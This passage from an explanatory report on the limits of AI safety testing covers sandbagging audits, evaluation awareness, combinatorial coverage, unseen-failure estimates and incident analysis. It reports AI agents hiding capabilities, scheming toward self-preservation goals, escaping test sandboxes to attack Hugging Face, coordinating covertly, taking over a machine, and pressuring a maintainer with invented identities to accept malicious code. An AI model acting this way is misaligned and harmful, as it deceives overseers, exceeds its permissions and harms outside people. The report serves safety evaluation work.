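These samples are very small. The audits caught all seven models in the third and fourth rows, but even if those were seven independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence. The trials weren't independent, because the models in each exercise shared a base model and a purpose.

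### How closely do planted problems resemble natural ones?

Planted sandbagging could be harder to find than sandbagging that arises on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in text that the testers could read. A model that had come to sandbag for reasons of its own might write those reasons down. The builders were also trying to defeat the testers, as a malicious developer might, but nobody would be doing so if the sandbagging had arisen by accident in training.

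Problems that arise naturally could also be harder to find than planted ones. A model with its own reasons for hiding something might adapt when testers tried to draw it out, which a model with a fixed habit can't do. A password-locked model also doesn't have to recognise a test, because it underperforms whenever the password is absent. The game therefore measured how well testers find a hidden ability, but not how well a model can judge when to hide one.

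Researchers can plant only problems that they can think of and know how to train into a model. A success rate of seven in ten therefore applies to the kind of problem planted, and isn't the chance of catching whatever might be wrong with the next model. Failures in these games are still informative, because testers who miss a problem that their own colleagues planted have little basis for claiming that they would find a subtler one.

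### Pan's assessment reliability

Pan uses the term *assessment reliability* for the chance that an assessment before release would catch a misaligned model. This is the detection power of the whole assessment, including audits, honeypots and trial use. The title of her July 2026 analysis is its conclusion: *SOTA alignment assessments don't strongly update us against misalignment* (SOTA means "state of the art").

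Avoiding that conclusion would require a very reliable assessment. By Bayes' rule, an assessment that never raises a false alarm would have to catch about 91% of misaligned models for a clean result to lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 1%.

Reliability also varies with the kind of misalignment. If 50 of 1,000 models misbehave openly and another 50 behave well whenever they suspect a test, an assessment that catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second catches half of the misaligned models overall. It misses 5 from the first group and 45 from the second, so the second group makes up half of the misaligned models before the assessment and nine-tenths of those that pass. A model that passes is therefore less likely to be misaligned than an untested one, but if it is misaligned, it is more likely to be the kind the assessment usually misses.

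Anthropic makes a related distinction between *coherent* misalignment, a consistent set of bad goals that influences most of what a model does, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances, perhaps very rare ones. When the circumstances are very rare, there are formal bounds on what testing can detect. Anthropic considers its audits more informative about coherent misalignment because it could appear on more occasions. For the context-dependent kind, Anthropic relies more on trial use and monitoring.

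### Perhaps current models have nothing to hide

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts the results only if it changes how the model behaves. Many people would expect today's models to behave the same whether or not they recognise a test, and there is evidence for this view.

Anthropic sets out three possibilities for Mythos Preview: it has no unknown dangerous propensities, it has some and hid them, or it has some that the assessment never brought out. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to have deliberately hidden any, because it is bad at keeping secrets. In long conversations, an automated investigator could get it to reveal a password it had been told to protect. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

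The weakness of this argument is that the secret-keeping tests are themselves capability tests, and a model with something to hide would have a reason to fail them. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out, but considers it unlikely because the SHADE-Arena scores follow a plausible trend across generations, which a model would struggle to imitate without reasoning about it in its text. But the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two other tests of covert abilities, which Anthropic calls surprising. Anthropic has "moderate" confidence that Mythos Preview has no unknown dangerous propensities.

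Real use provides better evidence because it isn't a test. Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its staff using the programming tool Claude Code, containing about 2,700 turns by the model. Pan reports that seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness of being tested, and none showed spoken awareness. If Mythos Preview had behaved much worse whenever it didn't suspect a test, Anthropic's staff would have had thousands of chances to notice.

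It is therefore reasonable to think that evaluation awareness hid fairly little in the models of early 2026. The case is weaker for later models, which react to tests more often and, in peralice's experiment, much more strongly. Awareness is also harder to measure than the reply assumes, because testers can count what a model writes about tests but have no reliable way to count the times it recognises a test without writing so. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists as a research priority evaluations that still work when a model can recognise them.

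### Opportunities that testers can't stage

Some situations would be hard to test even with much better simulations. Suppose testers want to know whether a model would take a real opportunity to escape correction, such as by copying itself to computers that its developer can't reach. Offering a real opportunity could cause the disaster the test is meant to predict, so they might offer a fake one. But a fake opportunity needs some safeguard to stop the escape, and a capable model might discover it. Models that understand computer systems better are harder to fool, so the test is least convincing for the models that would be most dangerous if they escaped.

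Good behaviour during Anthropic's internal trial use doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic notes that this use is less varied and less adversarial than its audits and may not reveal behaviour that emerges only in strange or extreme situations, so it relies on the audits for those. But it did not apply steering in the most realistic audits, and it has no direct evidence that steering would reveal misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real.

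A model could in principle also behave well for months after release to avoid getting caught. Its record would then look exactly like that of a model with good intentions. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, since they would probably have made mistakes that revealed the deception. This argument depends on the models not being capable enough to avoid such mistakes, so it gets weaker as models improve.

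Testers can still approach the real situation in steps. They could present the same temptation in a written story, then in a simulated office, then on a working but isolated computer, and record how the model's behaviour changes. If it misbehaved more as the setting became more realistic, that would be a strong warning. Unchanged behaviour would be somewhat reassuring, but testers would have to assume that the model would behave the same way when given a real opportunity as it did in the most realistic simulation.

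## Can tests cover the combinations of tools, models, users and settings?

Even a test that no model could recognise would show how the model behaves in only one arrangement of tools, software and users. After release, people put the same model into many others. Suppose a tester lists twelve factors that might matter: tool set, scaffold, memory, language, reasoning effort, standing instructions, session length, internet access, number of agents, other models at hand, the user's skill and the user's goal. With five options for each, the number of configurations is

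5^12 = 244,140,625

and nobody has written a prompt yet. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, running every configuration once would cost about $41 billion.

A tester who only wants an average can draw configurations at random, in proportion to their share of real use, and the rule of three holds however many configurations exist. But the average can be low even if the model is very dangerous in a few configurations. If there is only one such configuration among the 244 million, 10,000 random runs have a 0.004% chance of including it.

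### Covering every pair

Software engineers have long faced the same problem, and one of their answers is *combinatorial testing*. It assumes that most failures depend on the values of only a few factors. Testers then don't have to run every full configuration, as long as every small combination of values appears in at least one run.

Three on-off switches have eight joint settings, but four tests are enough to cover all four joint settings of any two switches: all off, only the first off, only the second off, and only the third off. A set of tests with this property is called a *covering array*.

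The twelve factors form 66 pairs, and each pair has 25 joint settings, which makes 1,650 pairings. Each run covers 66 of them, one for each pair, so covering them all takes at least 25 runs. Some overlap between runs is unavoidable, and by a rule of thumb in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), the number needed may be up to two or three times the minimum, or about 75 runs at most.

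If each factor has five options, covering every combination of options for any three factors takes at least 125 runs, and for any six factors at least 15,625. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to *v*^*t* × log *n*, where *n* is the number of factors, *v* the number of options for each and *t* the number of factors in each combination. It therefore rises slowly as factors are added, but quickly as the combinations get larger.

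Testing every pair or triple of settings can take far fewer tests than testing every full combination. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an Android phone app that has to work in 172,800 configurations. Testing them all at 15 minutes each would take about 24 staff-years. Covering every pair of settings takes 29 tests, and covering every triple takes 137.

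A tester who changed one of the twelve factors at a time from a standard set-up would need 49 runs and would cover only 594 of the 1,650 pairings, or 36%. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* recommends measuring this share, because nobody has shown that the software works under the untested combinations. AI developers could report the same figure for their own tests.

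### How many factors a software fault needs

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data. For each failure, they counted the conditions needed to trigger it. A microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes has a count of two. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. NIST's guide later added data on network security software. The table shows the cumulative share of failures that needed no more than a given number of factors:

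| Factors needed | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing only pairs of factors would have missed 38% of the network security failures. But no failure in any column took more than six factors to trigger, and NIST's *Our Research Program* says this holds for all, or nearly all, failures in thousands of reports. *NIST's Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they aren't guaranteed to find every defect.

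These studies count only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had enough information to tell how many conditions were involved. A failure that needs eight conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, so it would be less likely to enter the data. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo acknowledge that testers cannot know in advance how many factors the remaining faults involve.

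### Where the method breaks down for AI

A conventional program chooses what to do next through statements such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300". The NIST guide suggests that most faults are simple because few of these statements involve many variables. Of 7,685 such statements in the software of two aircraft models, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on three or fewer.

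A language model's network chooses its words by combining all the text it receives through billions of numerical weights, not through statements like these, so the explanation doesn't apply. Failures might still turn out to involve few factors. *TestifAI (2026)* notes that earlier uses of combinatorial testing in deep learning tried to cover diverse combinations without modelling how the factors interact.

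A covering array also needs a list of all the relevant factors and their options. The Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because it reached a higher horizontal speed than Ariane 4, which caused a numerical conversion in its software to fail. The higher speed alone was enough to trigger the fault, but a covering array would have found it only if somebody had put that speed on the list. Anyone can write a new tool or scaffold for an AI model after its release, which adds an option that no earlier test included.

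Engineers often test how a program handles a continuous quantity, such as temperature, by dividing it into ranges and trying one value from each. This works if the program treats every value in a range alike. But standing instructions and users' goals have no obvious ranges, and small changes in wording can alter what a model does.

The order of events adds still more combinations to test. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their conclusion to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible paths, even if everything else stays fixed.

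Random outcomes make each test more expensive. A conventional program usually does the same thing given the same input, so one run per test is enough. But a certain pairing of options might make a model fail in only 1% of runs, and ruling that out takes the usual 299 clean runs that include the pairing. Doing this for each of the 1,650 pairings takes at least 7,475 runs instead of 25, which would cost about $1.3 million at the Zero Energy price. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take almost 750,000 runs and cost about $126 million.

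Testers also have to recognise a wrong result, a difficulty software engineers call the *oracle problem*. They can check a billing program against its specification, which defines what each customer should pay. Without a specification, the easiest approach is to look for crashes. But a model doesn't crash when it gives someone a better protocol for growing a pathogen, and no document lists every harmful answer.

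Combinatorial testing can still be useful for AI. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues write in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (2024) that many conventional methods for high-trust software don't suit autonomous systems, but that ideas from combinatorial testing can add confidence. NIST suggests that measuring how much of the input space the tests cover may be the only way to judge whether they are adequate, because measures based on code don't apply to many AI components. Researchers have begun to use combinatorial testing on language models. *STELLAR* (2026), which tests applications built on these models, includes a comparison method that covers combinations of four features, since covering all combinations is infeasible.

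Seventy-five runs spread across every pairing will probably reveal more than 75 runs in one standard set-up. But they can't support the claim that the tests are effectively exhaustive, because that claim depends on fault data from conventional software.

### Dangers that exist only in combination

Two models can be dangerous together even if each seems safe on its own. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether models could write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B succeeded in at most about 3% of cases. Someone using both succeeded in 43% of cases, without getting round Claude's safeguards.

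Claude had failed because it almost always refused, while Llama had usually tried but lacked the skill. Results for the 15 pairings of a stronger and a weaker model ranged from 1.3% to 49.7%, so one pairing's result was a poor predictor of another's. These models are now obsolete. Jones and colleagues also relied on GPT-4 to judge the code, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. They recommend that developers keep testing combinations after release, because any new model could create a new risk. A developer's null result can therefore go out of date when a competitor releases a new model.

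*Safety is Non-Compositional (2026)* proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together when neither can reach it alone. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but can't send anything outside the company. Another can email anyone but can't read the records. They can leak the records if the first agent passes them to the second. The proof needs only three capabilities, two harmless ones and a forbidden one that requires both. It shows that testing components separately can't guarantee that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't show how often real systems have this problem.

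Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in a group. They attribute much of the difficulty to the loop between a model and its tools. A language model does a limited amount of computation in each pass, but with an external memory it can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. This is one reason a tool can add so much to what a model does.

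The effect of a change in the set-up can also depend on the model. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, built 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task and a set of tools. They varied four factors:

- whether the agent also had a long-term goal, such as preserving itself
- whether it was under pressure to pursue that goal
- how detailed a hint it received about how to do so
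- whether monitors could see its actions, its reasoning as well, or neither

Ruan and colleagues counted how often five older models schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued a misaligned goal. Adding a long-term goal had the largest effect, sharply increasing scheming in all five. A light hint was enough to bring the Qwen models close to the maximum rate, but OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similarly high rates. The effect of monitoring was mixed. The effect of a light hint on a Qwen model would therefore have been a poor guide to its effect on o1.

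SchemeArena's scheming rates don't measure how often agents scheme in ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it. The benchmark draws on 1,334 tools in 28 categories, which can be combined in about 268 million ways. The researchers used 935 combinations that GPT-5 had suggested as likely to encourage scheming, so those it classed as harmless were tested less. Another drawback of automatic generation is that the tools did not always suit the task. Human reviewers gave a sample of the scenarios only 2.93 out of 4 on this measure.

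More tests find more problems. *Who Tests the Testers? (2026)* increased the number of automatically generated test cases from 10 to 100 in two environments for tool-using agents. The larger sets of tests uncovered a broader range of unsafe patterns that rules derived from existing benchmarks had missed, but each increase added less than the one before. The paper concludes that complete coverage is unattainable in practice.

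Testing is harder still when many agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* argues that some failures develop and spread only after several rounds of interaction, so question-and-answer tests generally can't find them. It recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact in a controlled environment. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variation to the result. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved many agents, but it had no control group, so it can't show whether a single agent would have done the same.

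What a model enables depends partly on what its user can already do. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a trained microbiologist can do all of them except one piece of data analysis. A middling model can do that analysis but only two of the other steps. The model fails if we test it alone, and a trial with novices may also find no benefit, because novices can't do the steps that the model can't help with. But with the model's help, the microbiologist can complete all ten. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues enrolled only novices, so it provides little evidence about this case. Testers could recruit experts instead, but the missing step will differ from one expert to another.

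### When covering part of the space is enough

Testers don't need to run every configuration if the effects of the factors add up. Suppose that giving a model a web browser raises its score by five points, whatever the language, scaffold or user. If every factor works like this, testers can predict the score in all 244 million configurations by testing one standard set-up and 48 single changes to it. If pairs of factors also interact, they have to estimate 1,105 quantities, and if triples do too, 15,185, which is a lot of work but possible.

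Effects often don't add up so simply. In Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, extra reasoning helped greatly in one scaffold and hardly at all in the other. Testers can check for such interactions by predicting the scores of randomly chosen configurations and then running them. If 300 predictions in a row are correct, testers can be 95% confident that the predictions fail for less than 1% of configurations. But with 244 million configurations, that could still leave up to 2.4 million exceptions. Ordinary users will seldom encounter these exceptions if they are equally rare in real use, but an attacker can search for one.

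Some factors have a worst option that covers the others, so testers can test that option alone. In a capability test, the largest realistic budget is one example. If six of the twelve factors had such an option, 15,625 configurations would remain. But a higher option isn't always more dangerous. With one of the ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

### Restricting deployment to tested configurations

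Developers can also allow few enough configurations to test them all. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to schedule appointments. The developer fixes eight of the twelve factors, for example by allowing one scaffold, one agent and no internet access, and permits three options for each of the other four. That leaves 81 configurations. Testing each 300 times would take 24,300 runs, which is feasible for a short office task. Software around the model can then block any other configuration.

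Patients could still write anything, so testers would still have to sample their messages. But testers would no longer have to guess which tools the agent might have or which other agents it might interact with. Any change to the model, the calendar software or the list of tools would require new tests.

The restriction works only as long as the software enforces it. An agent that can find unknown security flaws might get access to a tool that isn't on the list, so the developer also has to show that the agent can't break out. This is harder to show for the most capable models, and if one does break out, the tests of the 81 configurations may not cover what it can do.

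Restrictions also do little to prevent harm outside the system. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the danger came from using two models together. A developer can control which tools its own model uses, but it can't stop a user from copying an answer into another company's model. A narrow product such as the hospital agent reduces this risk because it is of little use to an attacker. A general-purpose model is valuable largely because customers can connect it to their own tools and use it for tasks the developer didn't foresee, so the same restrictions would remove much of its value. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't enforce any of these restrictions.

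## What about dangers that no tester thought of?

Testers can only write a test for a danger they have in mind. They usually begin with a *threat model*, a description of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources. A developer that worries about novices making a pathogen writes questions about laboratory protocols, and one that worries about hackers builds a simulated network. If the threat model leaves out a route to harm, testers won't write a test for it. More trials and better elicitation in the existing tests won't fix this, although a tester might find the danger while looking for something else.

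A developer that knows it has run trials with novices but not with experts can report that gap, estimate the cost of the missing trial and add a safeguard in the meantime. It can't do this for a gap that nobody has noticed. Sometimes a few people in an organisation know about a problem, but the organisation ignores it when making release decisions. Both of the OpenAI cases below were partly like this.

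### GPT-4o's flattery

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to withdraw the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, but here the user meant no harm and was the person at risk. OpenAI's tests of general behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. People often enjoy being flattered, so their approval was a poor way to detect flattery.

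OpenAI had also tested each change in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. One change rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It also said it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A threat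 model can therefore go out of date when people start using a product differently.

### Agents that attacked real targets during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to decide which safeguards the models would need after release, but running the evaluation itself caused harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

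Several assumptions behind the set-up turned out to be false. The table draws on METR's investigation and on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents working on separate tasks can't communicate | They left messages for one another in a shared service meant for installing software |
| The test environment keeps agents off the internet | They got out by combining previously unknown flaws in that service |
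| An agent with an unsolvable task simply fails | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198 |
| These evaluations can run without the monitoring used elsewhere | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

OpenAI had tested and validated the environment before the incident. That validation was a null result, because the people checking for a way out had not found one.

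The agents' motive would have been hard to predict. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks online, while METR thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already discovered how to produce the correct final answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A tester would have had to imagine hundreds of agents breaking into a company to pass a check that didn't exist. One of METR's investigators wrote a personal post about the incident titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

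METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions.

The attack was less surprising because OpenAI already had evidence of the danger by July, although it had not added it to its threat model. In its technical report, OpenAI records that an agent left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had gained unintended access to the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the access. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July,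 OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and resumed its cyber evaluations. The leaders handling the outage didn't know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was also surprised later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

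AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not anticipated that they would use it to target people. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure isn't a general failure rate. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

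### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Testers can't list the dangers they have missed, but under some conditions they can estimate how likely they are to find a new one. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many of the insects there belong to species they haven't caught. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the species that have turned up only once:

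chance that the next find is a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of finds

Suppose a red team reports 500 harmful responses and sorts them into types. If 40 types have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next finding belongs to a new type is about 40/500, or 8%.

Of the 500 findings, 40 are the only one of their type. If we remove one of the 500 at random, there is an 8% chance that it would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 499. The method works because the next finding has about the same chance of being new, since the team will have seen 500 findings before it instead of 499.

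The 8% is the combined probability of all the unseen types, so we can't tell from it how many there are. There could be 80 types that each make up one in 1,000 findings, or 8,000 that each make up one in 100,000.

It is also a chance per *finding*. If the team held 50,000 conversations to get its 500 findings, with at most one finding in each, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is 40/50,000, or 0.08%. If those conversations resembled real use, a service handling a million conversations a day would produce about 800 failures of unseen types on its first day.

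In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these methods to software testing. He studied fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs to look for flaws. A "species" might be a path an input takes through the program, or a type of memory error. He hypothesized that the rare species a fuzzer has already found provide information about the even rarer ones it hasn't. He ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months, and the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision. This was encouraging because the standard methods assume random sampling, while the fuzzer chose its inputs partly based on earlier results.

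The approach can be useful even when testers have found no errors. Suppose a fuzzer has tried ten million inputs and seen 200 kinds of program behaviour exactly once each. The chance that the next input produces a new kind is about 0.002%. If any undiscovered error would count as a new kind of behaviour, the chance of triggering one can't be higher than that. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using the Good–Turing estimate in this way, as an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error.

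In practice, testers check their results repeatedly and stop when the numbers seem good enough, which makes them more likely to stop when the estimated risk happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that allows for this. A developer chooses a tolerance, say a 0.1% chance that the next session contains a failure of an unseen type, and a confidence level, say 95%. The developer can then check the bound after every session and stop as soon as it falls below 0.1%. This rule stops testing while the true chance is still 0.1% or higher at most 5% of the time. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

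The guarantee holds only if testers draw tasks at random from the mix the system will receive after release, or know how their own mix differs from it. They must also be able to recognise a failure and tell whether it is new. Li and colleagues show how a cheap AI judge can replace some of the human labels, but testers still need correct labels for the rest.

### When two teams find the same problems

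Another method compares the findings of independent teams. Suppose one team finds 40 types of failure, another finds 30, and 20 types appear on both lists. The first team therefore found two-thirds of the second team's types. If it also found two-thirds of all types, there are 60 in total. Together the teams have found 50 different types, so about ten remain undiscovered.

This assumes that a type found by one team is no easier than average for the other to find, which is unlikely. A model might have 40 obvious types of failure, each of which a team has a 75% chance of finding, and 200 obscure ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each team would find 40 types, and 23 of them would be on both lists. The formula would then give a total of about 70, when the true number is 240. The estimate is too low because the lists overlap mostly on the obvious failures, and a larger overlap makes the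 formula's total smaller.

There may be no useful total to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) draws on the theory of computing and finds no reason to believe the supply of undiscovered software vulnerabilities is limited in practice. Spring recommends distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks, while continuing to reduce the number of flaws. The Good–Turing estimate avoids part of this problem because it gives the chance of a new discovery, which can be small even when the number of undiscovered types is very large.

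### A different search finds different things

An ecologist who catches insects only by day can estimate how likely the next daytime catch is to be a new species, but cannot apply that estimate to moths that fly at night. Böhme likewise limits his hypothesis to species within the fuzzer's search space.

For AI, the search includes the people, prompts, tools and model that the testers use. Even if OpenAI had carefully tallied failures by isolated agents on solvable tasks, and new types had almost stopped appearing, the reassuring estimate would have contained no information about what 700 communicating agents do with impossible tasks. An attacker who uses unfamiliar methods is also conducting a different search, and testers need a new sample for each new version of the model.

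The testers' incentives affect the estimate too. Red-teamers who are paid only for new types of failure will avoid repeating themselves, so more types will appear exactly once. Red-teamers who are paid for every harmful response will write variations on whatever works, so fewer types will appear only once. Two teams paid in these different ways could report very different chances of a new discovery for the same model.

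The estimate also depends on how testers sort findings into types. If the red team with 500 findings had merged its 40 rare types into ten broader ones with four findings each, no type would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would have fallen from 8% to zero. Testers who choose the types after seeing the findings can therefore produce almost any estimate they like.

The oracle problem also affects the count. A reviewer who saw nothing wrong with GPT-4o's flattery could have read a million conversations without recording a case of it.

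None of these estimates takes severity into account. If a bad translation and a working plan for a biological attack are both unseen failures that occur once in a million conversations, they contribute equally to the Good–Turing estimate. To use the estimate in a decision about catastrophic harm, a developer would need a separate argument about how bad the unseen failures could be, and the failures already found are weak evidence of this. A developer could not have predicted how serious the attack on Hugging Face would be from a long list of minor reward hacks, in which agents took shortcuts to a higher score.

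### Three ways to widen the search

Since no estimate covers dangers outside the search that produced it, testers also need ways to search more widely. One is *structured hazard analysis*, which engineers use to look for dangers before an accident. In one version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of the people and machines that control the system and the commands and information that pass between them. Finally, they consider how each command could contribute to a loss if it is not given, is given when it is unsafe, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time.

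For OpenAI's evaluation, the loss might be damage to another company's systems, and one command would be the order to stop a run. Analysts would ask who can give that order, what they need to know and what might delay them. These questions are directly relevant to what went wrong on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the run continue, and to the internal team's observations in May, which didn't reach the right leaders.

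The message board would have been harder to find this way, because analysts can only draw connections that they know about or suspect. They would probably have drawn the shared service as a way for each agent to install software. A careful analyst might have asked whether two agents could affect each other through it, but this example was worked out in hindsight, so it isn't evidence that anyone would have asked. Hazard analysis has a weaker record here than the other methods, because it didn't catch any of the failures described above.

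An analysis can still justify a barrier before anyone has identified the route it will block. AISI now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and limit in advance what it could do. OpenAI concludes that developers should never rely on a single control, and should use several independent ones to prevent, detect and limit an attack. But an analysis can't prove that its list of routes is complete. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break possible catastrophes into steps and barriers, and warn that blocking one route leaves other routes and shared weaknesses to examine.

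The second method is open-ended exploration, in which testers use the system without a fixed list of questions and follow up anything odd. This was the only check that found any sign of trouble with GPT-4o before its release, when expert testers felt that something was off. Its weakness was that the testers had only a vague impression to set against favourable numbers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of such impressions, even when user trials look good.

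Automated exploration tries far more possibilities. Böhme's own fuzzers had found more than 100 bugs, including over 40 vulnerabilities, in large security-critical programs. But automated red-teaming of language models needs a definition of harm, so it still depends on a threat model. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that generates new attacks as it runs, but measures its coverage by how many of six preset threat categories it has triggered. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model is vulnerable to a threat outside those six. The system also measures novelty as distance from known attacks, so a new way of causing a familiar harm can score well on novelty.

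Searching old records can also reveal unexpected behaviour. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising the behaviours involved and reviewed millions of past runs. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of the machine to change the time. OpenAI's researchers found this run once they knew what to look for.

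The third method is incident reporting, which lets one organisation add dangers that another didn't expect to its own threat model. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The 44 incidents involved agents from more than one company, but we can't tell from them how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many other incidents went unnoticed or unreported.

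Reporting helped identify the attackers in July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

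OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day. Four days later, on 25 July, AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions. That left little time to redesign an evaluation, and the circumstances were different, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment while AISI had deliberately left internet access open. AISI's monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs within an hour. It is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

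## How does testing before release compare with what users find afterwards?

Users explore a model's behavior more widely after its release than testers do before it. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each spent one minute with a new model in its first week, they would use it for a total of 20 million hours. A team of 100 testers, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need 100 years to match that.

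### Weeks of testing, then a billion queries a day

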